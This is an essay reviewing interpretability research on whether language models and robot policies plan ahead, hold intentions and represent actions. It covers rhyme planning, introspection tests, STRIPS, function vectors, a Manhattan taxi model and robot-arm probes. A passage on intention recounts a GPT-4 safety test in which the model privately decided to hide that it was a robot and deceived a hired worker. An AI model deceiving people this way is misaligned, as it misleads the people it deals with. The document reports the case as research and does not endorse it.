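In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had represented possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line.

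Changing these features changed the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" in a poem about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

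Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built a stricter definition of planning on this study. A future word that a probe can read is not enough, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They require an internal representation of a word that

- causes the model to produce the word later (forward planning), and
- causes it to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

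After "The capital of Texas", for instance, a model may already represent "Austin". This doesn't count as backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

A simpler case that does count is choosing "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" because the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen studied this in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many errors. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the verb,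 and wrote "there are 1 dog".

The feature for a planned word such as "accountant" seems to raise the score of "an" partly through other features that select the article. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker than when the others could change.

The same models did much less planning in couplets. They planned the rhyme ahead but showed little sign of choosing earlier words to lead up to it. In the larger models, steering the end of the first line towards a new rhyme changed the sound at the end of the second line, about 40% of the time at best. The new second lines did not clearly lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered towards the new rhyme again, the model produced it about as often after the original line as after the new one.

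### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planned rhymes in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than one that used only word frequencies.

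One experiment tested whether models use the information about rhyme found at the line break between the first and second lines of a poem. It replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then ended with the other poem's rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. This almost never happened in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a probe could read the rhyme at the line break in those models too. They kept attending to the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break had probably arrived through attention and wasn't used to choose the rhyme.

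In Gemma, control of the rhyme passes from that last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from one position to the other. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, with rates from 40% to 90%, so a larger sample could easily give a different figure. The test counts any word with the right sound, so it shows that Gemma stores a rhyme at the line break, but not that it has chosen a specific word.

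*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. Much of the apparent conflict with Ma and Rui comes from definitions. *What's the plan?* counts a representation of the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui require the model to use a representation at the line break. The weaker criterion is easy to meet, since the last word of the first line already has the sound that the second line must end with.

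### Looking ahead in a story

A story can continue in many ways, unlike a rhyme, which has one obvious target. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each and used another model to identify 23,355 important events. They gave each event one or more labels for whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. They then trained probes on activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

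In all four models, the probes predicted at least the next four events better than a baseline that used only how common each label was. A reader could make similar predictions from the story so far, so this result alone doesn't show that the models plan. If two brothers have quarrelled over a will and are about to meet, for example, the next few events will probably involve their relationship. Jung and colleagues therefore also trained predictors on vectors, produced by a separate model, that summarised the text so far. The probes beat both main versions of these predictors only for the next event. For later events, the probes may be detecting only what the story already implies.

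They also steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction for events between characters. At one of the stronger settings, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where the probe did at least as well, steering in either direction reduced the share and often produced broken text. The OLMo result doesn't show that the model had planned those events, because the researchers steered it at every word from the beginning. Steering this constantly can change a story without revealing what the model would have stored at any given moment. Jung and colleagues say that the information they found "need not reflect a dedicated planning computation".

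### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can distinguish what they meant to say from what they didn't. The model read a sentence and had to name the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next message whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

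Lindsey then repeated the conversation and added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the inserted answer. To get this vector, Lindsey had recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The model was about to talk about bread at that point, so the vector is a reasonable imitation of a plan to do so. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having said it.

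The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words. A vector for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did the right vector when Lindsey added it only after the inserted answer. The model's verdict must therefore depend partly on its activations from before the word appeared, and not only on an inference from the conversation about what it would have said. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable models, and weaker in several others.

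Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action includes believing, just before doing it, that one is about to do it. Lindsey's injected vector acts as a false record of such a belief. But the model may only be checking whether "bread" matches something in its earlier activations, and the word could match a record of the conversation's topic just as well as a record of a plan. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism could be shallow.

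The ability is also unreliable. In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections produced confused or garbled replies. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

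*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injected-thought experiment in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often made one up. If models notice only that something is unusual, their reports are a poor guide to what they intend. The "bread" result is harder to explain this way, because only the matching word had the effect.

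### Does a planned rhyme count as an intention?

The most natural reason to call the planned "rabbit" an intention is that it meets Bratman's first expectation of intentions, that they prompt reasoning from ends to means. Once the model has planned "rabbit", it has to find a way to get there from a hungry man, and it uses "like a starving" to do so. Hanna and Ameisen test for backward planning, which is a small version of this reasoning.

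The planned word also directs what the model writes, unlike a forecast. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the record, the record is wrong. When a model reads someone else's text, its prediction of the next word is like the detective's record. When it writes, its prediction is like the shopping list, because it determines what comes next. In a paper discussed in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether some internal states of models resemble intentions more than beliefs because they direct output in this way. Some of the states at the line break in Haiku and Gemma do resemble intentions more than beliefs in this respect.

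Others have reached a similar conclusion by studying models' behaviour. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) says that large models probably carry out an implicit form of planning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal this, and then deceived the worker. The paper concludes that the model had a communicative intention only in a limited sense, because the goal came from the people running the test. But the source of the goal doesn't seem decisive, since a poet who writes a birthday verse for a client still intends the rhymes.

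Bratman's other conditions are harder to meet. An intention should rule out options that conflict with it, yet Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. This looks more like considering two endings than settling on one. Intentions should also be stable, but a planned rhyme matters for only one line. Aims trained into a model's weights, such as the hidden aims that J-lens words exposed in specially trained models, are better candidates for stability.

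Persistence after a setback is the hardest condition to test, though one of Hanna and Ameisen's results seems to show it. They took second lines written under steering towards a different rhyme, removed the last word, and had the models finish the lines without steering. The models still ended close to 60% of these lines with the original rhyme, but the first line was still in the prompt, so they could have worked out the rhyme again from its last word. Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps a goal until it has a reason to drop it. A model that works out the same goal afresh at every word would behave in much the same way without being committed to the goal.

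Some philosophers would reject the comparison even if a model passed all these tests. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions their words would need in order to mean anything, and that deferring to how other speakers use the words can't make up for this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It also warns against confusing intention with "intentionality", which philosophers use for the property of being about something. Even if a model's words are about rabbits, it doesn't follow that the model intends to write about them.

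The experiments so far suggest that models plan within a line of verse, but leave open whether they commit to the plan. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* likewise argues that tools for reading activations can't settle such questions alone. An experiment on couplets could test for commitment by letting the model plan to end a line with "rabbit" and then forcing an awkward phrase into the middle of the line. A committed model should find another way to end on "rabbit", whereas one that is only planning to rhyme should switch to "habit" as soon as that becomes easier.

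## How action is represented

If Anna intends to give Ben the key, she still has to hand it over. A full representation of this action covers when it is possible, what it changes and, for a robot, how to move the arm. Researchers in symbolic AI found an early way to write down the first two parts. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to one in which it can prove that a goal is true.

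### Handing over the key in STRIPS

STRIPS describes the world as a set of logical statements. It describes each type of action as an operator, which lists what must be true beforehand and which statements the action removes and adds. Two operators are enough for Anna and Ben:

| Operator | Preconditions | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand_over(x, y, z) | has(x, z), near(x, y) | has(x, z) | has(y, z) |
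| unlock(y, z, d) | has(y, z), fits(z, d), at(y, d) | locked(d) | unlocked(d) |

Suppose Anna has the key and is near Ben, who is standing at a locked door that the key fits. The goal, unlocked(door), doesn't follow from these facts, so the planner looks for an operator that adds it. Unlocking does, but Ben needs the key first. Handing over adds has(Ben, key), and both of its preconditions are already true. The plan is hand_over(Anna, Ben, key), then unlock(Ben, key, door). The planner can also prove that Anna will no longer have the key, and the same two steps work for any two people and any key that fits.

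Anything an operator doesn't mention stays the same, so nobody has to write that the door keeps its colour when the key changes hands. But a plan proved to work can still fail in practice if the operator's lists are incomplete. For example, Ben's hands may be full, or the lock may be frozen. McCarthy's example was a rowboat, which needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and it is easy to think of more conditions. The operator also doesn't describe movement. "hand_over" is only a label, and a robot would need a separate program to move its arm.

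### Carrying an operation from one prompt to another

Language models learn operations from text, and a vector can transfer some of these from one prompt to another. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave models lists of examples such as "hot: cold, tall: short" followed by a new word. The prompt has no instruction to give the opposite, so the model has to infer the operation.

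To find out what carries it, they took these steps:

1. They ran many prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged the output of each attention head at the last position.
2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the operation.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
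4. They kept the heads that helped most across all tasks. In GPT-J these were 10 of 448.

The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. Todd and colleagues then added the vector to a prompt that contained only a new word, or one with shuffled examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and past tenses.

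| Model | Word alone | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures leave out words that the models got wrong even with ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

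A function vector must trigger a computation in later layers, unlike the word-vector sums that turn "king" into "queen" by addition alone. If adding a fixed vector $v$ alone turned "hot" into "cold", adding it again would have to turn "cold" back into "hot". Then $2v$ would be zero, and so would $v$. This fits the finding that a function vector stops working when added near the end of the model.

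Some function vectors can be combined. For a list of countries, Todd and colleagues computed

$$v_{\text{capital of last}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{capital of first}} - v_{\text{copy first}}$$

With this sum, GPT-J produced the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. But the equivalent sum for translating the last word into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for ten examples. Each combination of function vectors therefore has to be tested, whereas STRIPS operators can be chained whenever their preconditions hold.

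### Limits of function vectors

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a simpler vector, the difference between mean activations on prompts with and without examples, on 12 tasks in six models. With this vector, the models gave the right past tense 82–98% of the time, but reversed the letters of a word only 3–39% of the time. For naming a broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", accuracy was 90% in one Gemma model and 9% in a Llama model. The vectors worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without examples, so they seem to select existing abilities rather than add new ones.

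Rewording the prompt had less effect. For the tasks that worked best, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points when a vector taken from one phrasing was used with the other phrasings.

Nadaf decoded the unsteered model's activations at every layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the right answer was never among the ten most likely words, yet steering worked. A probe with a hidden layer found the answer in five of those ten combinations. The activations came from prompts without the steering vector, so the result mainly shows that the vector can produce an answer that was not readable beforehand. After steering, the answer became much more readable in Mistral models, but hardly more so in Llama and Gemma.

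*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors come mostly from the colon before an answer in the prompt, and could not produce the effect in Gemma 3 models. In Shih and colleagues' tests, steering vectors of this kind worked only at unnatural lengths.

### A map of Manhattan and a compass

Giving the opposite of a word is a single step. An agent that takes many steps also has to keep track of its situation and its goal. TaxiGPT, a transformer trained from scratch on random walks through Manhattan, does this on a small scale. It reads a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, then predicts the next turn.

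About 99% of the model's turns were legal, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes had tangled streets. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the real layout. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map in the model's activations and traced the bad routes to errors in its record of its position on that map.

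Beckmann and colleagues computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the activations there and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18, these averages identified the current position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model uses the vectors, they subtracted the one for the current intersection and added the one for another intersection, where a different move led to the destination. The model chose the correct move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 scenes. It did so in 8% with vectors for random intersections and never without an edit.

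The map has counterparts to a STRIPS operator's preconditions and effects. For preconditions, an intersection's vector raises the scores of moves that are legal there and lowers the others. The full set of legal moves could be recovered for 99.4% of intersections. To test for effects, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's vector and fed in a legal move. The vector that grew most was the correct next intersection's on 76.6% of 8,934 streets.

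The direction of the destination has a separate code, which they call a goal compass. It is a circle, like the one for the days of the week. They sorted positions into 16 groups by the direction $\theta_b$ of the destination, averaged the activations in each group to get $\mu_b$, and combined the averages into two axes:

$$v_{\cos} = \sum_{b} \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_{b} \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b$$

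The dot products of an activation with the two axes form a pair of numbers. Scaled to length 1, the pair gives the cosine and sine of the direction to the destination. If the two numbers are equal and positive, the destination lies at 45°. The median error on new rides was 18.1°. When Beckmann and colleagues set the compass to a chosen direction for up to 12 moves, the taxi also ended up a median of 18.1° away from that direction.

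Without the compass, the taxi still follows the streets but no longer heads anywhere in particular. On the longest trips, the share of rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane of the same size changed almost nothing.

### Why the taxi leaves the road

The 4,516 intersection vectors lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, a case of superposition. In the test behind the tangled map, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Trips in this test were typically 32 moves from start to destination, compared with 9 in training. The signal for the current position weakens late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that hardly ever occurs in training. The vector for another intersection can then be more active than the one for the current position, and the model picks a move that would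 be legal there.

Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closer to the average for its own set of legal moves than to the average for any other set. The model also works out its position largely from its record of recent positions, which lets it recover after a mistake.

If a weak position signal causes the errors, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the correct intersection after every move, and the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test, which repeatedly forces the taxi onto unlikely detours, the share of successful rides rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. The results support their explanation of the illegal moves but leave many of the failed detours unexplained.

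A model can learn to represent direction without learning a map. Models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes represented direction with errors of about 23–26°, but fewer than a fifth of intersections could be read reliably from their activations. Models trained on random walks learned the map better, possibly because random walks cover many more routes than shortest paths do.

### Positions and distances in a robot's network

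TaxiGPT chooses among eight directions, but a robot arm moves continuously. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the mug" into arm movements. Most of the experiments use MolmoBot in simulated houses. MolmoBot includes a vision-language model, which receives the images and the instruction, and an action expert, which receives the arm's joint angles. The action expert uses information from the vision-language model to produce short sequences of commands.

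In simulation, the researchers could move the arm or an object instantly and record how the activations changed. They then trained linear probes and tested them in houses not used to train them. $R^2$ is the share of a quantity's variation that a probe explains.

| What the probe reads | Form in activation space | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the robot's hand | Three-dimensional subspace | $R^2$ = 0.92 |
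| Position of the target | Another three-dimensional subspace | $R^2$ = 0.75 |
| Distance to the target, 15–70 cm | Coarse code | $R^2$ = 0.81 |
| Distance to the target, under 15 cm | Fine code | $R^2$ = 0.70 |
| Contact with the target | One direction | 91.3% correct (65% by always giving the commoner answer) |
| Reaching, grasping, transporting or placing | Four clusters | 92% correct (25% by guessing) |

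A fourth dimension added nothing for either position. The geometry inside the subspaces is also close to the room's, since a straight hand movement produces a nearly straight path in the activations. The vision-language model receives no joint angles, so it must compute the hand's position from the images. The score for the target slightly overstates the probe's accuracy, because table heights differ between houses. Within a single scene, $R^2$ was 0.57.

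The network represents distance with two codes, a coarse one for long distances and a fine one for short distances. When the researchers erased 32 directions that carried the coarse code, $R^2$ fell from 0.84 to almost zero for long distances but stayed at 0.71 for short ones. Erasing the fine code lowered $R^2$ much more for short distances than for long ones. The probes for long and short distances had directions with a cosine of only 0.04, compared with about 0.23 for two probes fitted to the same range on different halves of the data, so noise can't explain the whole difference. The researchers think that one direction isn't precise enough both to cross a table and to close the gripper within a centimetre of the right place. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the precision.

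The probe could have been detecting timing rather than contact, since a robot usually touches the object at a predictable moment. To test this, the researchers moved the object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp. The probe still detected contact well above chance.

### Freezing the arm

MolmoBot's representation of the task stage failed a similar test. At each decision, the model receives the current camera images and images from eight steps earlier. The researchers replaced the earlier images with copies of the current ones, so that nothing appeared to have moved.

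During reaching, this moved the probe's reading towards "grasping", and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. During placing, the share fell by 68 points, so the gripper tended to open. During transport, the share did not change.

MolmoBot has no record of its previous commands, so it has to infer the stage of the task from what it sees. In its training examples, the arm probably stands still while the gripper opens or closes, so MolmoBot can mistake a pause for the moment to use the gripper. A STRIPS planner wouldn't make this mistake, because its plan records which step comes next, and a delay between steps doesn't change the plan.

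### Editing a belief and editing a command

In the action expert, the wrist joint's angles form an open arc with its ends far apart. A circle would be a natural code, because the joint can turn from −172.8° to 172.8° and those two limits are only about 14° apart in space.

One reason is that the joint has a limit, so the wrist never passes directly from one end of its range to the other. Another is that the action expert receives the angle as a plain number, which doesn't return to its starting value after a full turn. When the researchers forced the simulated joint past its limit through a full turn, the images and the vision-language model's activations returned to what they were at the start, but the action expert's activations did not.

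*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* then edited the wrist angle represented in the action expert. For every degree added, the next commands turned the wrist about a third of a degree the other way. When the edit was kept in place, the wrist turned back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the added angle. For example, if the wrist is already at the correct angle of 50° and a sustained edit makes the activations indicate 70°, the network turns the wrist back 20°, to 30°. The paper calls this kind of code a belief because it represents how things are, and changing it makes the robot compensate.

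A code for an action represents what the robot is about to do, so changing the code directly changes the command. For example, researchers searched for vectors that would reverse the gripper's command to open or close while holding the arm still. About 70% of the variation among these vectors lay along one direction, but using that direction alone also moved the arm somewhat.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers built the wrist edit from the activations alone but optimised the gripper edits to change the output. The gripper edits' success was therefore to be expected. Near the end of the action expert, however, the gripper edits pointed from the natural activations for an open gripper towards those for a closed one, and vice versa, which is better evidence for an action code.

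The researchers repeated part of the analysis on recordings from real robots, using MolmoBot and two other models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. In all three models, probes predicted the hand's position with an $R^2$ of 0.78–0.92 and the wrist's orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.52–0.69. The coarse and fine distance codes appeared again, as did a main direction for the gripper. With recordings, the researchers could not move objects or let the models control a robot, so they tested what the activations contain but not the compensating movements.

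### The belief-action gap

An agent can represent its situation correctly and still act badly, much as Kwon's models represented what a sender wanted without always acting accordingly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 grid of text symbols to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For each of its 3,194 decisions, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose left, right, up or down.

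The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not choosing the best action according to its own beliefs and preferences:

$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the belief, the probabilities that probes assign to each possible state $s$. $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the value the agent places on a state. Okcu and colleagues estimated $g$ from the agent's choices.

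Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in square A and a 20% chance that it is in square B. Going left is worth 3 from A and 1 from B, and going right is worth 1 from A and 4 from B. On average, left is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and right is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If the agent goes right, the gap is 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0. If it goes left, the gap is zero, even if it is really in B and left is a mistake, because the gap only measures how consistent the action is with the agent's belief.

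The average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. The probes placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after, so a more accurate reading of the state can't explain the narrower gap. The lower accuracy doesn't mean the model lost track of the agent's position, because the grid was still in the prompt.

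The estimated preferences are the weakest part of the measurement. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices on new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the preferences separately for the two conditions. Preferences that fit the choices better also make those choices look more consistent, so some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 could come from the better fit.

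In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. This observation doesn't depend on the estimates above, but three cases are only illustrations, and the question itself may have prompted the model to check.

### When the model settles on an action

Okcu and colleagues tracked 1,276 decisions as they formed by cutting off the reasoning at up to 80 points and forcing an answer at each. The preferred action changed six times on average, then stayed the same from about halfway through the reasoning (median 0.49). When a choice also appeared in the text, it typically came 523 tokens after the preference settled. The point where the preference settled can only be identified in hindsight, so it doesn't show that the model was committed in Bratman's sense and would have resisted a reason to change.

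Adding text easily changed the model's preferred action. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the second most likely action was correct. The model switched to that action every time when the probability of its eventual choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Adding neutral sentences instead changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

Edits to the activations did far worse. Adding a direction associated with a particular action at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal magnitude. A nonlinear probe on these tokens could still predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 from the length of the reasoning alone.

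This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the probe read how decided the model was, whereas the edit tried to change which action it chose, and a representation of one need not control the other. When the researchers replaced the entire activations at the 12 tokens with those from another decision, the model took that decision's action in only 20.8% of cases, even at the best layer. Most of what determined the action must therefore lie elsewhere, probably in the rest of the text, which the model could still read, so a small edit at those tokens was unlikely to have much effect.

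### Bets that don't change

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a similar result for gambling. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a drop in the price of a share they still own, than after a loss realised by selling. Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents this difference and whether it affects the model's bets.

The researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on "paper" prompts from its mean activation on "realised" prompts, using 756 matched pairs. In new pairs, the realised version lay further along this direction 91% of the time, and in prompts that asked for a bet, 81% of the time. They then steered the model along the direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "realised" or "paper", and the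 median change was zero at every steering strength.

A nearly identical direction also had little effect when Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify the outcomes. It raised the share the model called realised only from 14% to 20%. If an edit barely changes the model's judgement of whether a loss is realised, we can't expect it to change the model's bets much. However, the model's accuracy on this question was close to chance even without steering, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

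It is also unclear whether there was any effect on bets that could be controlled. In a separate test of 25 models, realised losses tended to increase bets, the opposite of their effect on people. In Gemma, prompts whose paper and realised versions differed more along the direction did not show larger differences in bets. Gemma may therefore represent the distinction but not use it for betting.

### What a failed edit can show

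The gambling and grid-world results show that reading a concept in a model doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour it seems relevant to. Each result applies to one kind of edit in one model, at particular layers and positions. Neither rules out that the model uses the information. There may be a second copy of it, it may be spread over many positions, or steering may need a different direction than reading does. When McCoy and colleagues successfully edited the same gpt-oss-20b, they changed every layer and position that should have contained the word they moved.

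The robot's wrist suggests another explanation. If a code is a belief, editing it can strongly shift behaviour in the direction opposite to the one intended, and a researcher who counts only intended changes would record this as a failure. Walsh and Barkett looked for effects in both directions and found none, but Okcu and colleagues' figure of 3.6% counts only changes to the intended action.

Finding that an edit leaves one behavior unchanged is more informative when the same edit clearly changes another. Removing TaxiGPT's compass stopped most of the longest rides from reaching their destination, but the model's moves remained legal. This shows that the model was using the compass, but didn't need it to make legal moves.
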